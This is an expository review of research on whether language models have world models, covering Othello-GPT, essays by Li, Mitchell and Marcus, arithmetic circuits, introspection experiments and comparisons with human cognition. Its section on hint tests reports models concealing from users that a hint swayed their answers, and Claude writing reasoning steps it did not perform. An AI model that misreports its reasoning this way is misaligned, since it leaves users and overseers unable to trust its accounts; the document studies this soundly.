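A projection is like a shadow. A ball, a coin and a can can all cast a round shadow, so a single shadow doesn't identify the object, but enough shadows from different angles do. Sutskever's argument is therefore plausible as a claim about how much information text contains, but it is less informative about what a model learns from that text in training. The taxi routes, for example, were all projections of the same street map, but apparently only the model trained on random walks recovered it.

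At the other extreme, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning predicted that no system trained on language alone would come close to human intelligence, however long it trained. The leading models of 2026 can't settle this, because they are also trained on images.

### Li's crow

Li's essay in The Gradient explains the Othello experiments with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their moves in a game of Othello and begins to call out legal moves itself. One of the players then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the discs on the board. When the other player secretly rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

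The story shows why the researchers needed each step. Legal moves alone could come from memorised openings. The seeds correspond to what a probe finds, but the crow might have laid them out without using them. Only the prank, which corresponds to an intervention, shows that the crow's moves depend on the seeds.

The parable is misleading about the mechanism, though. The crow adjusts the seeds after each move, but Othello-GPT has too few layers to update a finished board move by move. The network also labels discs as "mine" and "yours". A crow that did the same would have to replace every seed with the other kind after each turn. Li couldn't have known about the labels, which other researchers discovered later that year.

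Li also describes a more informative test that measures how much each disc contributes to a prediction. The researchers recorded the probability the network gave to a particular move, flipped one disc on its internal board and ran the network again. The disc's score was the drop in probability, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 would give a score of 0.09. They repeated this for every disc. The discs that made the move legal got high scores, namely the ones it would trap and the one at the far end of the line. The test shows which parts of the board a prediction depends on, but not how the network combines that information.

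Li defines a world model as "an understandable model of the process producing the sequences" and contrasts it with a long list of correlations. This definition is rather loose, since the process that produces an Othello game includes the board's state and the rules for changing it, and the experiments found only the state. Li and two others published a much stricter definition in 2025.

The essay doesn't specify what result would have changed Li's mind, but the intervention was a test that could have failed. The larger problem is the inference from Othello-GPT to LLMs. Li presents the crow as a stand-in for "a large language model", but Othello-GPT is a small network trained only on Othello games. Li acknowledges near the end that researchers know at most a small part of the world model behind a real LLM.

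### Mitchell's orrery and epicycles

Mitchell begins with older AI systems that got the right answers for the wrong reasons. One network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers were more common in the malignant examples than in the benign ones. Another played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Mitchell asks whether LLMs have something better than such shortcuts or just many more of them.

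For Mitchell, a world model should be causal, abstract, relevant to the system's tasks and efficient to use. Her essay is unusual because she describes how the evidence changed her mind. The first Othello paper didn't impress her, because its non-linear probe was powerful enough to work out the board itself. She reconsidered after linear probes also succeeded and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove that result. Researchers then found in 2024 that the network fills in its board using many narrow rules. She concluded that the board representation was causal and relevant, but that nobody had shown it to be abstract or efficient.

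She says the network is less like a modern orrery than like Ptolemy's astronomy, which described the planets' motion with circles moving on other circles, called epicycles. The comparison doesn't quite work, because Ptolemy's system could predict eclipses, as an orrery can, so the two would be about equal in Andreas's ranking. That ranking concerns which questions a model can answer, whereas the two differ in how simple the mechanism is. Othello-GPT shows that these properties can vary separately, since its board is easy to read and edit even though the network computes it in a complicated way.

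Mitchell also points out that the network couldn't easily adapt to a 10×10 board, though a person could. This is certainly true, but partly for the trivial reason that the network has one token per playable square of an 8×8 board, so it can't represent moves on the other 36 squares. A fairer test would add the missing tokens, train the network on a few 10×10 games and check whether it learned faster than a network trained from scratch.

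She guesses that people form more abstract models because their limited memory and processing speed keep them from storing the enormous numbers of specific rules that a large network can. Similar limits might therefore help machines too. The later work on planetary orbits gives this some support, since the transformers with the shortest context encoded the gravitational force best. But that experiment limited the input, not the number of rules a network could store.

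Most of Mitchell's evidence comes from small networks, and she concludes only that strong evidence for world models in LLMs is missing, not that LLMs have none. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* compares what LLMs encode about places to a map, and says their ability to track who is doing what in a story might count as similar to an orrery. She had seen little evidence of anything like a simulator.

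### Marcus's database

Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of things in some part of the world. Examples include a database of people and their addresses and a video game's record of where each character is. Marcus says even an ant has something similar. It keeps a running record of its position as it wanders, so it can head straight back to its nest.

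The argument is roughly that ordinary software stores explicit records of whatever it deals with, whereas nobody can point to the place in an LLM that holds all its information about one person, or to the procedure that updates this information. On this view, LLMs therefore lack world models, which is why they invent books, contradict themselves and make illegal chess moves.

Chess provides the best examples. When Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly explained that she can't, but in a game it tried to make that move. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3, a model designed for reasoning, to make illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Whatever the cause, these cases show that a model can state a rule correctly without reliably following it.

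The weakest step is from "nobody can point to it" to "it isn't there". Nobody could point to the board in Othello-GPT either until researchers trained probes to find it. Marcus's point about missing records could mean that the numbers are unlabelled or that they contain no such structure, and only the second would support the conclusion. Marcus accepted the Othello board as the one solid result of its kind and knew of nothing similar for more complicated games, but Mitchell had mentioned similar evidence from chess and mazes four months earlier.

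Mistakes don't prove that a world model is missing, because a model can hold the right information and still give a wrong answer, as the random-walk taxi model and Ding and Zhang's causal questions showed. In a technical note, Marcus cites a study arguing that LLMs encode simple facts faithfully but don't decode them faithfully. Marcus expects the encoding to become unreliable too when there are more facts or the logic is more complex. This prediction may be the most useful claim in the essay, because researchers could test it with probes.

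The broader claim is harder to test. After Grok 3 lost at a version of tic-tac-toe played with the letters y and z, Marcus wrote that other models might do better at this task but would still have the same underlying problem. On that view, a failure counts as evidence for the theory even though a success wouldn't count against it, and Marcus never says in the essay what would. Some of his examples, such as a puppy with five legs, also come from image and video generation, so they are weak evidence of how an LLM represents text.

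| | Li in The Gradient | Mitchell | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world model is | An understandable model of the process behind the sequences | Causal, abstract, easy to use and relevant to the task | A stable, updatable record of things in the world |
| Main evidence | The inside of one small network | The inside of several small networks | The output of chatbots and other products |
| What would change the conclusion | Not stated, though the intervention could have failed | Better answers to three questions about what a model can do, with no pass mark | Not stated |
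| Analogy | Seeds on a windowsill | An orrery and epicycles | A database |
| Mechanism | A board that the predictions depend on | Many local rules that fill in the board | Statistical mimicry, with no details |

None of the three essays relies mainly on evidence from inside a full-size LLM, though some such evidence existed. The study that read latitudes and dates from Llama-2 appeared in 2023, and Anthropic published its traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, between Mitchell's essay and Marcus's.

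### Proofs that nobody could have copied

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's models. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the hypothesis by imagining that each whole number $x$ above 1 is prime with probability $1/\ln x$. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to $n$ differs from the number this predicts by little more than $\sqrt{n}$. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library have verified the proof.

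Aaronson's title makes fun of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for models that stitch together pieces of their training text. There was no published proof for a model to copy, so the result rules out the idea that LLMs can only retrieve or lightly rephrase what they have read. Marcus's 2025 claim that "everything that they do is through mimicry" no longer holds in any ordinary sense of the word, because mimicry would have to include combining known methods to prove something new, which human mathematicians also do.

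But the proof doesn't show that Claude has a world model, even one of numbers, because a reliable checker can make up for unreliable guesses. Suppose a model guesses the next step of a proof correctly once in 100 tries. Without a checker, it would complete a ten-step proof once in $100^{10}$ attempts. If a checker immediately rejects every wrong guess, the model needs about 100 tries per step, or 1,000 in total. Real proofs are harder because Lean checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it leads anywhere useful, so someone or something still had to choose the direction.

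Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but attributes much of it to Alpöge, who guided the work for months. Marcus also credits Lean and its library of over two million lines of mathematics, which people built up over years. Few other fields have anything like this, so Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

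The warning about other fields is reasonable and fits Marcus's long-standing view that neural networks work best alongside explicit symbolic systems. But a checker can't write 17.4 million lines by itself, and Alpöge surely didn't write them by hand. Claude must have contributed a great deal that wasn't copying, and neither the proof nor Marcus's account of it explains what that was.

Marcus had been more careful in October, when OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic training data. OpenAI hadn't described the procedure or the failure rate, so outsiders couldn't tell which. The same problem arises with world models, because more than one mechanism could produce an impressive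 output.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to the proofs for another reason. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should give people insight, which the AI proofs have not done. Their argument is about what people understand, and it leaves open what the model represents. Still, the problem resembles that of understanding LLMs. Anyone can read every line of the Riemann proof, but Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to extract its ideas.

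### Easy questions, asked again and again

The best models still make mistakes on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions involving tasks like counting objects, following an arrow or reversing a string of letters. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

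For the usual score, the researchers simply took the share of correct answers. Their stricter score is the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question $j$ out of six, the score for a family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Each factor is the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct. Suppose a model gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right. Its ordinary score is 96%. The question with the mistake contributes a factor of $5/15$, so the strict score is 33%.

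The top five models scored 96% to 98% on the ordinary measure and averaged 85.8% on the strict one. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions.

Someone who agrees with Marcus might see these failures as evidence that the models lack a stable world model, but Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solved nearly every family at least once. This standard is generous, since a model can meet it with only one correct answer out of 16 across four different questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

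The benchmark can't show which of these views is right. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, which have little to do with what a model learned from text. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. People make mistakes on such questions too, so occasional mistakes don't prove that a world model is missing. Working alone with pen and paper, people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they answered each question only once, so their score on the strict measure is unknown.

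The kinds of mistakes are a little more informative. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a detail that the researchers had changed. We would expect this from a system that relies on stored patterns. But the models, mostly the smallest ones, also failed 132 times on simple text procedures, and in 42 of those cases the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one. Another AI model sorted the errors, so the counts are approximate.

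### Replies and new essays in 2026

In a March interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell said that dealing with new situations requires something like a world model, or a collection of them, and that she didn't think LLMs had that capacity yet. She hasn't changed that conclusion, but by August her emphasis had moved to measurement. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for studying machine cognition and could adapt those that psychologists use with babies and animals.

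According to the Chinese feature article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), Mitchell complains that "world model" has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks. If people use the term that way, no experiment could show that an LLM has a world model.

Some companies also use "world model" for a different kind of product. Fortune (2026) quotes Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, who describes world models as systems that learn the structure of space and time, including how light falls and how objects respond to force. When Marketplace (2025) interviewed Marcus about "large language models versus world models", the contrast was partly between LLMs and systems of this kind. Building a better simulator won't show whether an LLM contains a representation of the world.

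The debate over whether LLMs have general intelligence has the same weakness as the arguments from proofs and benchmarks, because it is about what models can do, and settling it wouldn't explain how they do it. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they judge LLMs by increasingly demanding achievements, as people judge one another. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores aren't the same as flexibility in the real world.

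Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who also worked on the taxi model, take a position between Li's and Mitchell's. Downes (2026) summarises their view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They distinguish between having concepts, tracking the state of the world and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. They argue that LLMs can do all three, but with many mechanisms running in parallel and without the human preference for a single simple principle. Othello-GPT, with its one board and thousands of rules, fits this description well.

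Some recent essays still claim more than the evidence supports. The introduction to Barenholtz's *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality* says that an LLM stores no facts and "no model of the world". This is hard to reconcile with Barenholtz's own experiments, in which Llama-2 held some information about where places lie within a country.

### What an essay can and can't do

The essays draw distinctions that are easy to lose in technical papers. Li uses the example of a crow to distinguish information that is present in a system from information the system uses. Mitchell distinguishes getting the right answer from having a model that is easy to use and adapts to new situations. Marcus uses the example of a queen to show the difference between stating a rule and following it. Each distinction suggests a kind of test: editing the representation, changing the task, or comparing a model's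 statement of a rule with its behavior.

The essays also corrected two popular oversimplifications. The phrase "just autocomplete" describes what an LLM is trained to do, but the Othello experiments showed that such training can produce an internal board that nobody specified. A fluent system also doesn't necessarily understand what it writes. Li declines to say whether the crow understands Othello, and Mitchell's examples of rulers and paddles show how good performance can hide a crude shortcut.

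However, an analogy can't replace an explanation of the mechanism. A reader who knows the story of the crow still can't work out what Othello-GPT will predict after a given list of moves. Nor can readers tell which of an LLM's answers will be wrong just from accepting that it isn't a database. An essay can come with evidence that others can check, as Cammarata's did with its technical companion, but the support for its claims then comes from the experiments.

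Such an experiment could test Marcus's explanation of illegal chess moves. Researchers could have an open LLM play from a list of moves until it tries something illegal, then use a probe to read the board from its activations. If the probe had worked earlier in the game but now found no accurate board in any layer, that would support Marcus's explanation. If the board was correct, the researchers could strengthen its signal and see whether the model switched to a legal move, as the taxi model often did. Balogh and Jelasity have done part of this with small chess models, but nobody seems to have done all of it with a full-size LLM.

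## What models say about their own workings: the case of addition

When Marcus tested ChatGPT on chess, it stated a rule correctly and then broke it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, adds two numbers correctly but then describes a different method from the one researchers found inside it. If models could describe their own computations accurately, looking for a world model would be much easier, because researchers could ask the model about it.

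### Two paths to 95

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Haiku does it instead. The attribution graph for this sum contains two paths that run in parallel, shown here in simplified form:

```
about 36 + about 60 ------> sum is near 92 ---+

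|

+---> 95

|
ends in 6 + ends in 9 ----> sum ends in 5 ----+
```

One path estimates the size of the answer. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This feature acts like one entry in the addition table that children memorise.

Neither path carries a 1. The last digit alone would allow 85, 95 or 105, and the model uses the estimate to choose between them. If it took the candidate nearest to its estimate, the estimate could be wrong by up to four and the answer would still be right. An estimate of 92 would lead to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. This method requires far less memorisation than learning all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, since there are only 100 pairs of last digits.

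The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic exercises. The researchers found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in academic references, where a journal's volume number and founding date determine the year. When they replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9" in one reference, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. One part of the model therefore does the same calculation in very different texts. Nobody has shown this for the "Texas" features.

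### The method Haiku described

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They traced how Haiku computed the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the school method.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition and to do addition separately. It describes carrying because it imitates the many explanations people wrote in its training text. The model couldn't learn from text how to add within its own layers, so it had to develop its own method during training.

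Haiku's description gives a valid method, and Haiku does seem to look up 6 + 9 in something like a memorised table. An attribution graph misses part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out a carried 1 somewhere. But the description leaves out the estimate, which the graph shows clearly. The description is good evidence of how people explain addition, but not of how Haiku adds. A self-description is useful as evidence only if it changes when the computation changes.

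### Arithmetic in other models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already found a less tidy mechanism in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching to find the parts that mattered for prompts such as "226 - 68 =", then narrowed these down to 200 neurons in each of 16 layers. About 91% of those neurons followed a recognisable rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to numbers in a certain interval. Each rule favours many answers, but when their effects are added together, the correct answer, 158, scores highest.

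To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The models still got many of the covered sums right because several rules support each answer. Llama's mistakes came from slightly weaker total support for the correct answer, even though more neurons applied, on average, to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right.

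Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use a bag of heuristics rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums. But the researchers chose the categories of rules themselves, and a network may not divide its work that way. Llama also represents any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that the school method needs.

Later work found more order in how models store numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models the activations for a number $a$ as a combination of

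$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

With a single value of $T$, this is a helix, like a spiral staircase. The height gives the number's size and the angle gives its place in a repeating cycle. When $T$ is 10, all numbers with the same last digit have the same angle. The 6 in 36 is six tenths of a turn and the 9 in 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the angle for 5. Haiku's two paths also work out size and last digit, although the helix was found in a different set of models. As in Othello-GPT, an orderly representation may coexist with many narrow rules.

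Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, explain a common error in addition. A model that writes an answer from left to right has to choose the hundreds digit before it writes the tens. They found that LLMs look only one digit ahead to guess whether there will be a carry. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the ones digits produce a carry. They do, since 7 + 5 = 12, and the answer is 402, but a model that looks only at the tens has to guess. The shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more, because the carries become more complicated.

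### Does written reasoning mention the hint?

Haiku described its method after giving the answer, so the description can't have influenced the answer. Reasoning models write out their thinking first, and that text becomes input for everything that follows, so it may be part of the computation. It can still leave out what decided the answer.

Researchers test this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A much more often than to the other options, the hint must have influenced it. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions this influence. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites results in which models acknowledged the hint as little as 25% of the time.

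It makes a large difference which text the researchers check. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the models' thinking with the answers they show to users. The gap was widest in three models:

| Model | Hint acknowledged in the thinking | Hint acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A user who reads only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint. The overall rates are less certain because they depend on the judge. Models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to one automatic judge and 82.6% according to another.

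*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* repeated the 2025 test on thirty models, including much newer ones. A person designed the experiments, and AI agents at Redwood Research ran them. Anthropic's reports had suggested that its recent models hardly use such hints any more, but every model tested still followed them to some extent. All thirty were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because models sometimes find the right answer without help on a second try. Excluding the questions where this happened reduced the median gap to 19 points.

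This retest also has weaknesses. The agents couldn't reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1, and an older Claude model rated the same reasoning as much less candid than a newer one did. Many of the newest models show only a summary of their thinking, so the full text may have mentioned a hint that the summary left out.

Tracing a model's internal computation is a more direct way to check its written reasoning. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but Anthropic found no sign of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. Written reasoning can therefore be accurate for one problem and invented for the next, and readers can't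 tell which from the text alone.

### Can a model notice an inserted concept?

The hint tests can show that an account is incomplete, but not whether a model has any access to its own activations. Lindsey (2026) tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by inserting a concept and asking the model whether it noticed. Anthropic published the first version of the paper in October 2025.

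To get a vector for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by the word for that concept, then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations. To succeed, the model had to write coherently, name the concept correctly, and say yes before mentioning the concept. If it mentioned the concept first, it might have worked out the answer by reading its own strange output.

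Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect anything. Lindsey also tested whether the vectors just make the model say yes by injecting them during unrelated questions whose answer is "no". The model didn't say yes more often. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

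In another experiment, which didn't mention injections to the model, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey had added the "bread" vector to the activations before the word, the model more often said it had meant it, and it invented a reason. Adding the vector after the word had no such effect. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say a word, and that this check doesn't give it the real reason for the word.

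Lindsey is cautious about the results, writing that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Injection creates an unnatural situation, and most of what the models said about their experience can't be verified. Lindsey also requires a report to come from an internal representation of the model's own state, but acknowledges that the experiments don't show this directly.

### Something odd, probably an apple

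In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each task, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

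Even the detection is less impressive than it looks, because the injected Qwen model also said yes to unrelated questions. At one of the more effective settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers. It claimed to detect injections more often than either of these, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the detections.

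Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested a simpler explanation, that models respond to anything unusual. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but the researchers left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't distinguish these trials from real injections.

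They add that even a perfect detector wouldn't prove introspection. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. The message would be accurate and would depend on the activations, but the program would have no representation of its own state.

Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. Their objection also applies less to the forced-word experiment, where the result depended on which concept Lindsey inserted and when. Some reports therefore depend on the model's activations. But detecting that something is odd is very different from describing how the model added 36 and 59.

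### Training a model to describe activations

Researchers can train a model to report on a model's workings, instead of relying on what a model can report by itself. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes LLMs that take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Part of their training is to predict the text before or after the point where the activations came from. The tests included activations from models that had learned something in additional training and did not mention it in the text. The oracles' own training had included no activations from such models.

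A fluent answer from an oracle may still be a guess, because activations contain a lot of information about the prompt. The oracle could recognise an addition problem and give the usual explanation about carrying. A good test would be to change only the estimate of the sum in Haiku's addition circuit and check whether the oracle's description changes accordingly. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) identified problems with two of the standard training tasks and proposed better conversations, activations from several layers and a stronger input signal.

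*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a built-in check. One model describes an activation vector in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from those words alone. A poor reconstruction shows that the description left something out, but a good one doesn't prove that every statement in the description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The mention of dogs is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model represented dogs.

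### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe why they did something and give a plausible reason instead. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen on quality, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. Singh and colleagues also cite 1997 work by Asher Koriat, which found that people's judgements of their own memory can be based on superficial cues such as familiarity.

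The parallel with the hint tests is close, since in both cases something irrelevant influences a choice and the explanation leaves it out. Lederman and Mahowald see a similar parallel with their own results. They read Nisbett and Wilson as saying that people detect that something unusual has happened and then make up what it was, much as Qwen guessed "apple".

But people are right about some of what they do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that people can describe and control some of their brain activity, such as a deliberate plan to go shopping, though they don't notice most of it. Someone who says they carried the 1 has often done so, and may have written it down. They learned the procedure and the words for it together, whereas Haiku apparently learned the words from people who add differently from the way it does.

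This also makes the resemblance hard to interpret. LLMs learn from many human explanations, including mistaken ones, so a model could give similar mistaken explanations without sharing whatever causes people to make them. Researchers can at least compare a model's account with its activations, then run the same sum again with one part of the activations changed, which Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do with their shoppers.

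## Comparing language models with human minds

Haiku and a schoolchild can both add 36 and 59 and get 95, but they add differently. Their answers don't show this. Researchers know it because they traced Haiku's features and because children write down the digit they carry. Most comparisons between LLMs and people lack such evidence for at least one side. The same behaviour can come from different mechanisms, so a claim that LLMs have world models like ours, or lack the ones we have, requires some knowledge of the mechanisms in both.

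### How psychologists infer a mental model

Psychologists infer most of what they say about human world models from behaviour. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object. People took longer to answer the further one object had to turn to match the other, as if they were rotating it in their heads. Mary Hegarty's later studies of pulleys suggest that people imagine a machine's parts moving one after another.

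A defender of LLMs can fairly ask why behaviour should count as evidence of a world model in people but not in machines. Rejecting all behavioural evidence would mean rejecting much of what psychologists know about mental models. Because researchers can intervene on a network, the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is better than the evidence that people mentally represent a pulley.

Human world models may also be less coherent than these comparisons assume. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, although Reno is further west. People seem to infer this from the positions of the two states, much as a probe can estimate a city's latitude from its country. Vafa and colleagues didn't give their tests to taxi drivers, whose mental maps of Manhattan might also contain some impossible streets.

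The defence works only for behaviour that is hard to explain without a model. Shepard and Metzler relied on a specific pattern in the response times, and nobody could have memorised the answers. An LLM has read far more than any person, so memorisation is a more serious alternative explanation for its behaviour. A behavioural test of an LLM therefore needs unfamiliar problems and controls for simpler strategies.

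### Pulleys described in code

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, adapted the pulley problems for LLMs. The models had to estimate a system's mechanical advantage:

$$\text{mechanical advantage} = \frac{\text{length of rope pulled}}{\text{height the weight rises}}$$

With an advantage of 4, a person needs only a quarter of the force but must pull four metres of rope to raise the weight one metre. Systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage, but a pulley fixed to the ceiling may only redirect the rope. For example, a single movable pulley gives an advantage of 2, and adding two ceiling pulleys that only redirect the rope leaves it at 2.

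The models received each diagram as TikZ, a code for drawing figures. Robertson and Wolff thought this use of TikZ would be unfamiliar to the models. The first study used 810 diagrams with advantages from 1 to 5. The diagrams differed in irrelevant details such as rope thickness and contained unconnected parts as distractors. Four models from 2023 and 2024 were given each diagram five times.

GPT-4o did best, with 26.1% of its answers exactly right, while always giving the same number would have scored 20%. Its estimates rose with the true advantage, which explained 42% of their variation, compared with 4% to 18% for the other models. The number of pulleys predicted the estimates best, and Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models mostly counted pulleys, leaving out the distractors. Pulley size affected Claude 3 Opus's estimates about 40% as much as the number of pulleys did, so their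 claim that the models ignored irrelevant features is not quite true of that model.

In the second study, the models compared each working system with one whose parts lay in random places, and chose which had the greater mechanical advantage. They chose correctly 80.7% of the time on average, but their explanations were often wrong. GPT-4 justified one correct choice by saying that the system had more pulleys, when both had three. Claude's score of 92% was slightly inflated, because the working system was on the right in 110 of its 150 trials and Claude did better on those. The published scores imply that it got 108 of them right, but only 30 of the 40 with the working system on the left.

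A jumbled system might be easy to spot just because its coordinates don't line up, so the third study used broken systems that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight when the rope was pulled. The two models tested averaged 50.8%, no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 55.3%, but it got different pairs right when the working and broken systems swapped places.

Robertson and Wolff infer that the models represented roughly how the parts were arranged, but not how they passed on force. The results fit this inference, although part of the drop may come from a change in wording, since the third study asked which system needed less force. The third study also made the conclusion more cautious. *LLMs have "mental" models* (2025), an abstract of the same project covering only the first two studies, says they challenge the idea that LLMs are "only" next-token predictors, while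 the full paper finds "mixed support" for world models.

Robertson and Wolff tested no people on these diagrams, so it's unclear how many would have noticed the subtle faults. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) compared models with people on image-based problems and found the models well behind on every kind of mechanical problem. Yet the largest models did particularly well on pulleys. This doesn't fit well with the theory that models fail because they can't simulate a machine, since people seem to use simulation for pulleys too. Both studies tested models that are now old, so neither shows how current ones would do.

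### Centaur: predicting what people choose

Centaur is an LLM trained to make the same choices as people, including their mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned the model to predict each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices, adding only 0.15% as many weights as Llama already had.

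Their measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(c_i)$$

where $p(c_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the choice $c_i$ that the person actually made. Lower is better. The table converts each score into a typical probability, $e^{-\text{NLL}}$.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
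| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

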